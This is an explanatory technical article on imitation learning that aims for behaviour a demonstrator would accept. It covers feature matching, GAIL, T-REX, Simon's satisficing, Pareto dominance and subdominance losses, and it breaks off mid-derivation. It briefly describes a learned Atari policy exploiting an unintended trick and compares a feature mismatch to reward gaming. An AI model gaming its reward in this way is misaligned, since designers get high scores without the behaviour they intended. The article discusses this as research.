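# Imitation learning that aims at behaviour the demonstrator would accept

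## What imitation learning usually optimises, and the case for a different target

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of a person or another system that already has it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to program. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) count ALVINN among the field's earliest successes. In this late-1980s project at Carnegie Mellon University, a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units drove a vehicle from camera images. Most methods since then try to reproduce what the demonstrator did, or to do at least as well on a reward function that they infer. A smaller line of work aims for behaviour the demonstrator would accept. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of this approach in *Imitation Learning via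 Focused Satisficing*.

### The setting

At each step of a task, the world is in some *state* (for example, a spacecraft's position, speed and angle). An agent takes an *action*, such as firing an engine, and the world moves to a next state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or a probability for each action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The *demonstrator* is the person or policy whose trajectories were recorded, and the *imitator* is the policy that an algorithm learns from the recordings.

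The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, also attaches a reward or a cost to each state. The total reward over a trajectory is its *return*, and the negative of the return is its total cost. Much of the work below builds the cost out of *cost features*, measured quantities of which the designer assumes that less is better: a lander's distance from its pad, for instance, or its angular velocity. Write $f_k(\xi)$ for the sum of the $k$-th feature along a trajectory $\xi$. A linear cost function is then

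$$\mathrm{cost}_w(\xi) = \sum_k w_k f_k(\xi),$$

where the weights $w_k$ fix how much each feature matters next to the others.

The learning algorithm receives states and actions, but not the weights the demonstrator gives to competing goals, which the demonstrator could seldom specify. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Although both were competent drivers, they did not believe they could write down the weights for driving well. They reported that, in practice, engineers tweak a hand-written reward until the behaviour looks right.

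### Copying and matching

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, using recorded state-action pairs as labelled examples and no cost function. Its best-known problem is compounding error, in which the policy makes a small mistake, reaches a state the demonstrator never visited, and makes a larger mistake because it has no example to follow there. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) gives this as the reason cloning tends to need large amounts of data. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) observes that, with several noisy demonstrators, cloning can generally do no better than choose the action that the largest number of them took.

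Abbeel and Ng's alternative is *feature matching*. They suppose that the demonstrator has one fixed cost function with unknown weights $\tilde w$, and they look for a policy $\pi$ whose average feature totals equal those of the $N$ recorded trajectories $\tilde\xi_1,\dots,\tilde\xi_N$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}[f_k(\xi)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_k(\tilde\xi_i) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Multiply each equation by $\tilde w_k$, add them up, and a guarantee about cost follows:

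$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}[\mathrm{cost}_{\tilde w}(\xi)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{cost}_{\tilde w}(\tilde\xi_i).$$

If the imitator's vector of averages matches the demonstrator's, the imitator's expected cost equals the demonstrator's average cost, even when the weight vector $\tilde w$ is unknown. If the two vectors of averages are within $\epsilon$ of each other and $\tilde w$ has length at most 1, the costs differ by at most $\epsilon$.

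Abbeel and Ng find such a policy with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. In each round, their algorithm picks the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls to $\epsilon$ or below. The final result can be a mixture of policies from the list, with one chosen at random at the start of each run. In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm mimicked all five, including the unsafe ones. When the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy.

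The guarantee covers only averages. If a pilot lands 1, 1, 1 and 9 metres from the pad, an imitator that always lands 3 metres away matches the average exactly, but lands farther from the pad than the pilot did on three of the four landings. A mixture of a reckless policy and a timid one can also match the averages, even though no single run resembles anything the demonstrator did.

Many policies share the same feature averages, and many weightings explain the same behaviour; weights of zero make any behaviour optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey, 2008) resolves this ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the most random distribution over trajectories that matches the feature averages. When actions have predictable outcomes, each trajectory's probability is proportional to $\exp(-\mathrm{cost}_w(\xi))$. High-cost trajectories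 are exponentially rare but not impossible, so the method can work with imperfect data, though it has trouble with very imperfect data. In 2022, Ziebart and colleagues called the exponential model particularly sensitive to poor outliers. A terrible demonstration is so improbable under sensible weights that the fit shifts the weights to accommodate it.

*Generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, is Ho and Ermon's method, and it replaces the list of features with a second neural network. This network, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and outputs a number $D(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that the pair came from the imitator and not from the demonstrator. Training alternates between the two networks. The current policy runs and yields fresh trajectories; a gradient step makes the discriminator better at separating them from the recordings; a reinforcement-learning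 step then changes the policy so as to lower $\log D$, which makes its behaviour harder to tell from the demonstrator's. Formally the procedure looks for a solution of

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $H(\pi)$ is an entropy term that favours randomness. With the best possible discriminator the first two terms measure, up to a constant, how far apart the two policies are in the frequency with which they visit each pair of state and action. On a simulated 3D humanoid GAIL equalled the demonstrator's performance with every amount of data that Ho and Ermon tried, while cloning never got past 60% of it. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine proposed in 2017, gives the discriminator a particular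 form, so that the same kind of training also yields an explicit reward function.

Ho and Ermon also proved that inverse reinforcement learning is closer to copying than it looks. If you fit a cost function with no restriction on its form, then optimise a policy for it with the entropy term included, the policy visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator did. When the method works perfectly, it therefore reproduces the demonstrator's bad habits at their original rate.

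### Aiming above the demonstrator

Much of the field does not see this as a defect. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write that an imitator is not generally supposed to outperform the expert, though they also report growing recognition that learners pick up the errors of suboptimal experts. Some researchers had long wanted imitators to do more than match the expert.

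In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected that feature matching binds the imitator on both sides: it will do almost as well as the demonstrator, and almost as badly. Their remedy needs one piece of prior knowledge, the sign of each weight. A designer who knows that collisions are bad and speed is good can write every feature as a cost with a non-negative weight. Syed and Schapire then set the imitator against an adversary who chooses the weights. In terms of costs, the game is

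$$\min_\pi \; \max_{w \ge 0,\; \sum_k w_k = 1} \; \sum_k w_k \left( \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}[f_k(\xi)] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_k(\tilde\xi_i) \right).$$

The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the imitator compares worst with the demonstrator, so the imitator in effect minimises its largest shortfall on any feature. The value of the game is never above zero, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. If the value is below zero, the imitator beats the demonstrator's average on every feature, so its expected cost is lower under any weights with the allowed signs.

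Syed and Schapire tested this in a small driving simulator with a deliberately bad demonstrator, who drove slowly, collided 2.23 times per second and left the road 8 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced those figures. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It did equally well without demonstrations, which suggests that the improvement came from knowing in advance whether each feature was good or bad, and owed little to the demonstrator. The demonstrations did matter when the demonstrator drove fast and was indifferent to collisions: the imitator kept the speed and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second. However, the algorithm's guarantee still compares only the imitator's average performance with the demonstrator's average.

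Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, did away with hand-made features and required a ranking instead. Their method, T-REX, takes demonstrations in order from worst to best and trains a neural network $\hat r$ to assign rewards to states in such a way that the higher-ranked of two trajectories has the larger total. It models the probability that $\tilde\xi_j$ is better than $\tilde\xi_i$ as

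$$P(\tilde\xi_i \prec \tilde\xi_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s\in\tilde\xi_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s\in\tilde\xi_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s\in\tilde\xi_j} \hat r(s)},$$

and training raises this probability for the pairs in the ranking, usually on short stretches of the trajectories in place of the whole. Ordinary reinforcement learning then optimises a policy for $\hat r$. If the network has captured what makes the better demonstrations better, its reward goes on rising past the best of them, and the policy can follow it there.

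T-REX learned to play eight Atari games from twelve ranked demonstrations per game, produced by partly trained agents. Its policy outscored the best demonstration in seven games and scored zero in the eighth, *Hero*. The widest margin was in *Q\*bert*, where the policy scored 32,346 points against 800 for the best demonstration. This was also the oddest result, because the learned reward tracked the true score poorly in that game. The policy had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. This is a success if the target is return, but a player who had supplied those demonstrations might not recognise it as the game they meant to teach.

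Rankings also take work, and people get them wrong. When workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, their pairwise rankings agreed with the true scores between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. Trained on these rankings, T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Ziebart and colleagues regard such annotation as a burden to avoid.

### Demonstrators who settle for enough

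Most of these objectives assume that the demonstrations are close to optimal for one fixed cost function, though some methods need only part of this assumption. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert tries to optimise a reward "without necessarily succeeding", and their imitator reproduces any shortfall. Syed and Schapire, like Brown and colleagues, drop near-optimality but still assume that a single fixed cost or reward underlies all the demonstrations. Cloning has no explicit cost function, but it trains on each recorded action as if it were correct.

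People fit this picture badly. Ziebart and colleagues note that even experts vary from one attempt to the next, partly because people see and move imprecisely and reason with limited time and information. They argue that no automatic procedure can choose the right model of these errors in general without strong assumptions about the person. Shah and colleagues add that a demonstrator's standard can shift as they gain experience or tire, or when the weather changes. Demonstrators may also be satisfied with an imperfect result. For example, a novice may be happy to land a simulated lunar lander slowly and jerkily, but in one piece. An algorithm that assumes this landing is near-optimal has to find weights under which the jerks score well.

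The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had given a theory of such people in "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955). He argued that real decision-makers lack the information and computing power to find the best option, and described an easier method, which is to set an *aspiration level*, look at the options as they come, and stop at the first one that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, can take the first offer that reaches an acceptable price, without working out what every later buyer might have paid. "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment" (1956) introduced the word *satisficing* for this, along with a model of a foraging animal that can survive by such a rule with no utility function to maximise.

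If demonstrators satisfice, a recording is weaker evidence than inverse reinforcement learning assumes. It shows that this trajectory was good enough for this person on this occasion, by a standard that does not appear in the data. Shah and colleagues point out that an imitator that matches or even beats the average reaches that standard only in expectation, and they conclude that neither cloning nor inverse reinforcement learning offers a useful guarantee for the individual demonstration. Abbeel and Ng had left a judgement of this sort to the designer, who could look through the policies that the algorithm returned and pick one with acceptable performance. Shah and colleagues want to build the judgement into training, where the learner, without ever being told the standard, has to judge whether the demonstrator would accept what the imitator does.

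## A formal definition of acceptable behaviour

Shah and colleagues describe a demonstrator's standard as a collection of limits on cost. They call each limit an *aspiration* and write it as $(w, \nu, t, t')$. The vector $w$ weights the cost features, the number $\nu$ is a threshold, and $t$ and $t'$ are the first and last steps of the stretch of trajectory that the limit covers. A trajectory $\xi$ meets the aspiration if and only if

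$$\mathrm{cost}_w(\xi_{t:t'}) < \nu,$$

where $\xi_{t:t'}$ is the part of $\xi$ from step $t$ to step $t'$. With a linear cost, the left-hand side is the weighted sum of feature totals over that stretch alone. An *aspiration set* $\Omega$ contains every aspiration that the demonstrator holds on one occasion. The trajectory is *acceptable*, in symbols $\xi \in \mathrm{Satisf}_\Omega$, if it meets all of them.

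Suppose that a pilot of the simulated lunar lander cares about two features, distance from the pad and rotation, each summed over the steps of the landing. Landing A has a total distance of 40 and a total rotation of 15. Landing B has a total distance of 20 and the same rotation, but more of the rotation comes just before touchdown. The pilot holds three aspirations:

| Aspiration | Weights (distance, rotation) | Stretch | Threshold | Cost of A | Cost of B |
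|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near the pad | (1, 0) | whole landing | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Do well enough overall | (1, 3) | whole landing | 90 | 85 | 65 |
| Be steady at touchdown | (0, 1) | last 20 steps | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The pilot accepts A and rejects B, although B scores better on both aspirations that cover the whole landing. Within one aspiration, a good score on one feature can make up for a bad score on another, at a rate set by the weights, but nothing makes up for missing an aspiration altogether.

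Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed a simpler rule of this kind. Someone who compares jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige may have no common scale for the four. Simon's rule counts an option as satisfactory if it reaches a separate level on each. He used separate levels on the grounds that people do not in general have weights for comparing the components of a mixed outcome. Apart from the treatment of exact ties, Shah and colleagues' 2025 definition reproduces this rule when every aspiration puts weight 1 on a single feature and 0 on the others. It can also represent a demonstrator who does have weights for comparing features.

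### The probability of acceptance

Each demonstration $\tilde\xi$ has its own aspiration set, so different standards can lie behind two recordings of the same pilot. Write $\mathrm{Satisf}_{\tilde\xi}$ for the trajectories that are acceptable by the standard behind $\tilde\xi$. Shah and colleagues do not try to estimate these standards. They look for a policy that maximises the probability of acceptance,

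$$P\big(\xi \in \mathrm{Satisf}_{\tilde\xi}\big).$$

Both trajectories in this expression are random. The demonstration $\tilde\xi$ is a draw from the population of demonstrations, including ones the learner has not seen. The imitator's trajectory $\xi$ varies because the policy's actions and the world's responses may be random. The comparison makes sense only if both trajectories come from the same task, since a lander that starts farther from the pad travels farther however well it flies.

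A policy is *γ-acceptable* if this probability is at least $\gamma$. Shah and colleagues call this γ-satisficing, and their definition reuses $\Omega$ for the set of acceptable trajectories.

Policies that fail in different ways can have the same $\gamma$. A policy that lands perfectly in nine runs out of ten and crashes in the other is 0.9-acceptable if every demonstrator would accept the landings and reject the crash. A policy that makes the same gentle, slightly inaccurate landing on every run is also 0.9-acceptable if one demonstration in ten comes from a pilot strict enough about accuracy to reject it. The definition also doesn't account for the size of a failure, so narrowly missing a threshold lowers the probability as much as wrecking the lander.

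Ziebart and colleagues had defined a closely related quantity in 2022. A trajectory *Pareto-dominates* a demonstration if it is no worse on any cost feature:

$$f(\xi) \preceq f(\tilde\xi) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f_k(\xi) \le f_k(\tilde\xi) \ \text{ for every } k.$$

Ziebart and colleagues call behaviour *γ-superhuman* if $P\big(f(\xi) \preceq f(\tilde\xi)\big) \ge \gamma$. Behaviour that is 0.78-superhuman equals or beats at least 78% of demonstrations on every feature at once. The term overstates the requirement, because ties count and an exact copy of a demonstration therefore Pareto-dominates it. They argue that the ideal goal of imitation learning, and of artificial intelligence more broadly, is to reach $\gamma = 1$ on the whole population of human behaviour. *Superhuman Fairness* (2023), by Omid Memarrast, Linh Vu and Brian Ziebart, extended the aim of outperforming each demonstration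 to classifiers, replacing a trajectory's cost features with measures of performance and fairness.

Anyone with the recordings and the features can estimate how often a policy Pareto-dominates a demonstration, but the probability of acceptance can't be estimated from the recordings alone because it depends on weights and thresholds that do not appear in them. For tasks with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues replace the feature totals of a single run with averages over a policy's runs, and they leave the case of very few recordings per task to future work. The 2025 definition instead applies to individual runs.

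### Why Pareto dominance guarantees acceptance

Pareto dominance is useful because it can settle the question of acceptance without the missing information. Take any aspiration $(w,\nu)$ that covers the whole trajectory and has non-negative weights. If $\xi$ Pareto-dominates $\tilde\xi$, multiply each inequality $f_k(\xi)\le f_k(\tilde\xi)$ by $w_k$ and add them up:

$$\mathrm{cost}_w(\xi) = \sum_k w_k f_k(\xi) \;\le\; \sum_k w_k f_k(\tilde\xi) = \mathrm{cost}_w(\tilde\xi) \;<\; \nu .$$

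The imitator's cost is below the threshold. The same argument works for every other aspiration in the set, so $\xi$ is acceptable. Acceptance is *guaranteed* in the sense that it follows for any weights and thresholds.

The first inequality is a theorem in the 2022 paper. Ziebart and colleagues stress that it holds even if every demonstration has its own weights, which they consider more realistic than one fixed set. They compare the imitator with one demonstration at a time, so no two demonstrations need to share weights. Shah and colleagues add the step from cost to acceptance. They state their theorem in terms of zero subdominance, a hinge-loss condition that requires the imitator to outperform the demonstration by a margin on every feature, and their proof uses Pareto dominance as an intermediate step.

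The published proof omits the final "$<\nu$" above. It moves directly from "costs no more than the demonstration" to "acceptable", which is valid only if the demonstrator accepts the demonstration itself. If the threshold is 5, the demonstration costs 8 and the imitator costs 7, then the imitator Pareto-dominates the demonstration, but the demonstrator rejects both. The missing premise appears elsewhere in the paper, where Shah and colleagues say satisficing theory implies that people select the behaviour they demonstrate because it is acceptable to them. It is therefore an assumption of the whole approach as well as of the theorem.

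The premise can fail. The human lunar-lander recordings in Shah and colleagues' experiments range in return from −419 to 303, and it is easy to imagine a player disowning the worst of them. Whether people accept their own recorded behaviour is an empirical matter, but the damage to the guarantee is simple to work out. If demonstrators reject a fraction $\delta$ of their own demonstrations, then

$$P\big(\xi\in\mathrm{Satisf}_{\tilde\xi}\big) \;\ge\; P\big(f(\xi)\preceq f(\tilde\xi)\big) - \delta .$$

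Suppose an imitator Pareto-dominates 80% of demonstrations, but the demonstrators would reject 10% of their own demonstrations. The imitator's behaviour is then guaranteed to be acceptable in only 70% of cases, because all the rejected demonstrations could be among those it dominates. The true loss is unlikely to be much smaller than 10 percentage points, since the demonstrations people reject are mostly bad ones, which are the easiest to dominate.

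### Why nothing weaker guarantees it

No weaker condition gives an imitator the same guarantee. An imitator that is slightly worse on one feature, for instance, does not have it, even if it is far better on most others. Neither paper states this converse as a theorem about thresholds, so the derivation that follows is not taken from either.

Suppose that the imitator is worse than the demonstration on some feature $j$. Give that feature weight 1 and every other feature the same small weight $\varepsilon > 0$. The difference in cost is

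$$\mathrm{cost}_w(\xi)-\mathrm{cost}_w(\tilde\xi) = \big[f_j(\xi)-f_j(\tilde\xi)\big] + \varepsilon\sum_{k\ne j}\big[f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big].$$

The first bracket is positive, so the whole expression is also positive when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, however large the imitator's advantages on the other features are. If the threshold $\nu$ lies between the two costs, a demonstrator with this single aspiration accepts the demonstration and rejects the imitator.

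For example, suppose a demonstrated landing has a distance total of 40 and a rotation total of 10, and the imitator's landing has totals of 5 and 11. Most people would call the imitator's landing better. However, if a pilot gives distance a weight of 0.02 and rotation a weight of 1, the demonstration scores 10.8 and the imitator's landing scores 11.1. If the pilot's threshold is 11, the imitator fails. These preferences would be unusual, but nothing in the recording rules them out.

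In the 2022 paper, Ziebart and colleagues let an adversary choose any weights between zero and a fixed cap, and they compute the most by which the imitator's cost can exceed the demonstration's. Their formula implies that this maximum is zero exactly when the imitator Pareto-dominates the demonstration. They also say that when their method dominates a demonstration on a cursor-pointing task, no possible weights could give the demonstration a lower cost than the imitator's behaviour.

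A designer who knows more about the demonstrator can guarantee acceptance without Pareto dominance. If rotation matters at most ten times as much as distance, the worst case for the imitator above is a weight of 10 on rotation and 1 on distance. Its extra unit of rotation then adds 10 to the weighted total and its 35 fewer units of distance subtract 35, so the pilot is certain to accept. Shah and colleagues make no such assumption, so only Pareto dominance can guarantee acceptance in their setting.

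Under the assumptions of the theorem, the two papers' quantities stand in a fixed order:

$$P\big(f(\xi)\preceq f(\tilde\xi)\big) \;\le\; P\big(\xi\in\mathrm{Satisf}_{\tilde\xi}\big).$$

Every γ-superhuman policy is γ-acceptable, but a γ-acceptable policy may fall far short of being γ-superhuman. The rate of guaranteed acceptance is therefore a lower bound on the actual rate, and it can be a very loose one. If the features were independent and had no ties, one randomly chosen demonstration would dominate another with probability $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the number of features. For the six features that Shah and colleagues use for the lunar lander, that is 1 in 64. Real features tend to rise and fall together, which makes dominance more common, but adding a feature never does.

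In the slides for their 2022 talk, Ziebart and colleagues point out that the set of best trade-offs that dominate every demonstration shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and can become empty. This can happen with only two demonstrations. Suppose one pilot lands in 10 seconds with a jolt of 9, and another lands in 30 seconds with a jolt of 2. To dominate both, the imitator has to land within 10 seconds with a jolt of at most 2, which may be physically impossible.

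A compromise landing of 20 seconds with a jolt of 5 dominates neither pilot's landing, so its rate of guaranteed acceptance is zero. Both pilots might still accept it. The quick pilot might accept any landing under 25 seconds with a jolt below 12, and the gentle pilot any landing under 40 seconds with a jolt below 6. Each would then accept both their own landing and the compromise. If the imitator copied the quick landing instead, its guaranteed rate would be one half, but the gentle pilot would reject the landing. A learner that maximised the guaranteed rate directly would therefore prefer copying one pilot to a compromise that both would accept.

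*Value-Aligned Imitation via focused Satisficing*, an earlier workshop version of the 2025 paper, lists this kind of compromise as an advantage of satisficing. When people's aspirations are much lower than what an autonomous system can do, a learned policy can satisfy people with different objectives well enough. This benefit depends on the gap between what people demonstrate and what they would tolerate. The theorem cannot rely on this gap, because it must also hold for a demonstrator whose threshold is only just above the cost of the demonstration.

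### Why a good average is not enough

The rate of guaranteed acceptance shows how poor a target the average cost is. For example, if three demonstrations of the same task have costs of 2, 4 and 12 on a single cost feature, their mean is 6. An imitator whose cost is always 6 matches the average but is guaranteed acceptable for only one demonstration, the one with a cost of 12. An imitator whose cost is always 5 beats the average and is still guaranteed acceptable for only that demonstration, while one whose cost is always 4 is guaranteed acceptable for two.

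With one feature, the guaranteed rate of an imitator with a fixed cost is the share of demonstrations that cost at least as much. A rate of one half requires a cost no higher than the median, which can be far from the mean. If the worst demonstration cost 30 instead of 12, the mean would double to 12, and so would the cost of an imitator that matched it. An imitator with a cost of 4 would still have a guaranteed rate of two thirds.

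The average cost also does not determine the rate. A policy with a cost of 2 on half of its runs and 10 on the other half averages 6, like the constant imitator. Its runs with cost 2 are guaranteed acceptable for all three demonstrations and its runs with cost 10 for one, so its rate is $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac23$, twice that of the constant imitator.

This argument against averages depends on standards that differ between demonstrations. If one fixed threshold applied to all three, it would have to be above 12, because the demonstrator accepted a trajectory that cost 12. An imitator with a cost of 6 would then always be acceptable. The same holds for several features, as long as costs are linear and aspirations cover whole trajectories. A trajectory whose feature totals equal the average of several acceptable demonstrations has a cost equal to the average of their costs,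 which is below $\nu$ because each of those costs is below $\nu$.

Feature matching therefore guarantees acceptable behaviour for a demonstrator with one unchanging aspiration set, provided that each run, not just the mean over many runs, matches the demonstrated averages. The guarantee fails if the demonstration with a cost of 2 came from a day when the demonstrator would have rejected anything above 3. We should expect such days if, as Simon suggested, the aspiration level rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they struggle to find them.

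### What the guarantee assumes

The features have to capture what the demonstrator cares about. Shah and colleagues construct a small example in which the features don't. Every state adds 10 to the only cost feature, except the success state, which adds 0. The demonstration passes through four states before it succeeds, for a total of 40. One imitator succeeds after six states, for a total of 60. Another fails after two states, and the failure state brings its total to 30. The failed run Pareto-dominates the demonstration, so the theorem counts it as acceptable even though it never reached the demonstrator's goal.

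Shah and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the features and the task. They compare it to reward gaming, in which a learner earns high reward without doing what the designer wanted. They also concede that a formal guarantee may be impossible when the designer does not know which features the demonstrator uses.

The designer must also know the sign of each weight, as in Syed and Schapire's game. This requirement excludes demonstrators who value something the designer has entered as a cost. For example, if collisions count as a cost, an imitator that avoids every car and does no worse on the remaining features Pareto-dominates Abbeel and Ng's demonstration of deliberate collisions, even though the driver would have considered it a complete failure.

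Costs must also never fall when a feature rises, but the relationship need not be linear. Shah and colleagues allow positive weighted sums of monotonic transformations of the features, so a demonstrator may mind the tenth metre of error far more than the first. The proof works for any cost that meets this requirement, including one equal to the worst single feature. It does not work for quantities with a best value in the middle. For example, a driver who likes to stay about 30 metres behind the car in front objects to both 5 metres and 200. The designer can use the deviation from 30 metres as the feature instead, but has to know the driver's preferred distance to do so.

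The theorem requires that the demonstrator judge the imitator by the same standard that guided the demonstration. Simon suggested that aspirations rise as good options become easy to find. If so, a demonstrator whose imitator reliably behaves acceptably may come to expect more. The theorem still shows that the behaviour is acceptable by the old standard, but that standard may no longer be the relevant one.

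Finally, Shah and colleagues explicitly restrict the theorem to aspirations over whole trajectories. Suppose that a demonstration costs 5 in each half, while the imitator's trajectory costs 1 in the first half and 8 in the second. The imitator has the lower total cost, 9 against 10, but a demonstrator who requires the second half to cost less than 6 accepts the demonstration and rejects the imitator. For such standards, Shah and colleagues use a separate version of their training objective, which compares shorter portions of trajectories called snippets. This requires a way to decide which portions correspond. For example, if the imitator descends twice as fast as the pilot, it may be touching down at a step where the pilot was still halfway to the ground.

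## Subdominance, a trainable measure of falling short

Most learning algorithms improve a policy through many small adjustments, each of which slightly lowers a loss. The probability of acceptance cannot serve as that loss because it depends on unrecorded weights and thresholds. The rate of guaranteed acceptance depends only on measured features, but it cannot serve either, because it changes in jumps. In the earlier example, the three demonstrations have costs of 2, 4 and 12. An imitator that costs 11 dominates only the worst of them, and so does one that costs 4.1. A small improvement between those costs leaves the rate at one third, so the rate does not indicate that an imitator at 4.1 is close to dominating a second demonstration. *Superhuman Fairness* gives this discontinuity as one reason why maximising the rate directly is difficult.

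Ziebart and colleagues also worried that an imitator may dominate the training demonstrations so narrowly that it fails to dominate new ones, and that when demonstrations conflict, there may be no trajectory that dominates them all. They therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with *subdominance*, which measures how far a trajectory is from dominating a demonstration by a margin.

### The hinge and its margin

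For a single cost feature, subdominance is

$$\mathrm{subdom}^k_{\alpha_k}(\xi,\tilde\xi) = \big[\alpha_k\big(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big)+1\big]_+ ,$$

where $[x]_+$ stands for the larger of $x$ and 0. Plotted against the imitator's feature total, this is a hinge: flat at zero on the left, then a straight line that climbs with slope $\alpha_k$. In the general definition the constant 1 is an adjustable number $\beta_k$, but Ziebart and colleagues fix it at 1 for training and learn only the *hinge slopes* $\alpha_k$.

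The loss is zero only when $f_k(\xi) \le f_k(\tilde\xi) - 1/\alpha_k$, so the imitator must beat the demonstration by a margin of at least $1/\alpha_k$, in the feature's own units, to avoid any loss. With a slope $\alpha_k$ of 0.5, the margin is 2. If the demonstrated total is 12, an imitator with a total of 10 or less has no loss, an imitator that ties at 12 has a loss of 1, and each further unit adds 0.5. A steeper slope requires a smaller margin but makes the loss grow faster when the imitator falls short of it.

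A trajectory has several features, and there are two ways to combine their losses:

$$\mathrm{subdom}^{\Sigma}_{\alpha}(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\sum_k \mathrm{subdom}^k_{\alpha_k}(\xi,\tilde\xi), \qquad \mathrm{subdom}^{\max}_{\alpha}(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\max_k\, \mathrm{subdom}^k_{\alpha_k}(\xi,\tilde\xi).$$

If a landing falls short on three features, training with the sum acts on all three losses at once, while training with the maximum acts only on the largest.

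Both versions bound the quantity that the learner cares about. An imitator that is worse than a demonstration on any feature has a loss of at least 1 on that feature, and therefore at least 1 in total. The average loss over the demonstrations can't be smaller than the share of demonstrations that the imitator fails to dominate, which gives

$$P\big(f(\xi)\preceq f(\tilde\xi)\big) \;\ge\; 1-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{subdom}_\alpha(\xi,\tilde\xi)\big].$$

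An average subdominance of 0.3 means that the imitator dominates at least 70% of the demonstrations. If demonstrators accept their own demonstrations, they also accept the imitator's behaviour with probability at least 70%. An average of 1 or more guarantees nothing, because the bound is then zero or negative. Using the maximum gives a bound at least as tight as using the sum, because the maximum never exceeds the sum.

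A margin in fixed units causes trouble when tasks differ in size. Ziebart and colleagues compared a long and a short movement of a computer cursor and found that one absolute margin was tight for the long movement and far too wide for the short one. The long movement also had too much influence on what the algorithm learned. For such cases they define *relative* subdominance,

$$\mathrm{relsubdom}^k_{\alpha_k}(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\left[1-\alpha_k\,\frac{f_k(\tilde\xi)-f_k(\xi)}{f_k(\tilde\xi)}\right]_+ ,$$

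in which the margin is a fraction $1/\alpha_k$ of the demonstrated total. A slope of 5 asks the imitator to come in 20% lower. The slope has to exceed 1, because no positive cost can come in 100% lower. The relative form has a weakness of its own, which follows from the division. Its gradient is $\alpha_k/f_k(\tilde\xi)$, so a demonstration with a total close to zero on some feature exerts a very strong pull, and a total of exactly zero makes the formula undefined.

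### Why poor demonstrations drop out

Where the hinge is flat, small changes to the imitator don't change the loss. A demonstration that the imitator already beats by the full margin therefore has no effect on the next adjustment. The others are the *support demonstrations* for that feature, the ones for which

$$f_k(\xi)+\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\;\ge\; f_k(\tilde\xi).$$

The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose decision boundary depends only on the training examples near it or on its wrong side.

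Suppose the imitator has a cost of 5 and the slope stays at 0.5. The demonstrations with costs of 2 and 4 contribute losses of 2.5 and 1.5, and the one with a cost of 12 contributes nothing. If the worst demonstration had a cost of 30, or 1,000, the losses would be the same, although the demonstrations' average cost would be higher. A very good demonstration also has limited influence, because the loss from each support demonstration changes with the imitator's feature value at the same rate, $\alpha_k$, however far ahead the demonstration is.

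This works without anyone labelling the bad demonstrations or modelling why people make mistakes. But a demonstration drops out of the loss entirely only if it is bad on every feature. A lander that plummets spends little time in the air, so its summed distance from the pad may be the lowest in the data set. It would then remain a support demonstration for distance and pull the imitator towards short flights long after its other features had stopped affecting the loss. Ziebart and colleagues say that low-quality demonstrations are *typically* easy to dominate, but how often that holds depends on the features.

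### Two identities from 2022

The adversary from the 2022 paper, who may choose any weights up to a cap, gives subdominance a meaning in terms of the demonstrator's unknown weights. Leave out the constant 1, so that there is no margin, and let the slopes be the caps. The most by which the imitator's cost can exceed the demonstration's is

$$\max_{0\le w_k\le \alpha_k}\;\sum_k w_k\big(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big)=\sum_k \alpha_k\big[f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big]_+ ,$$

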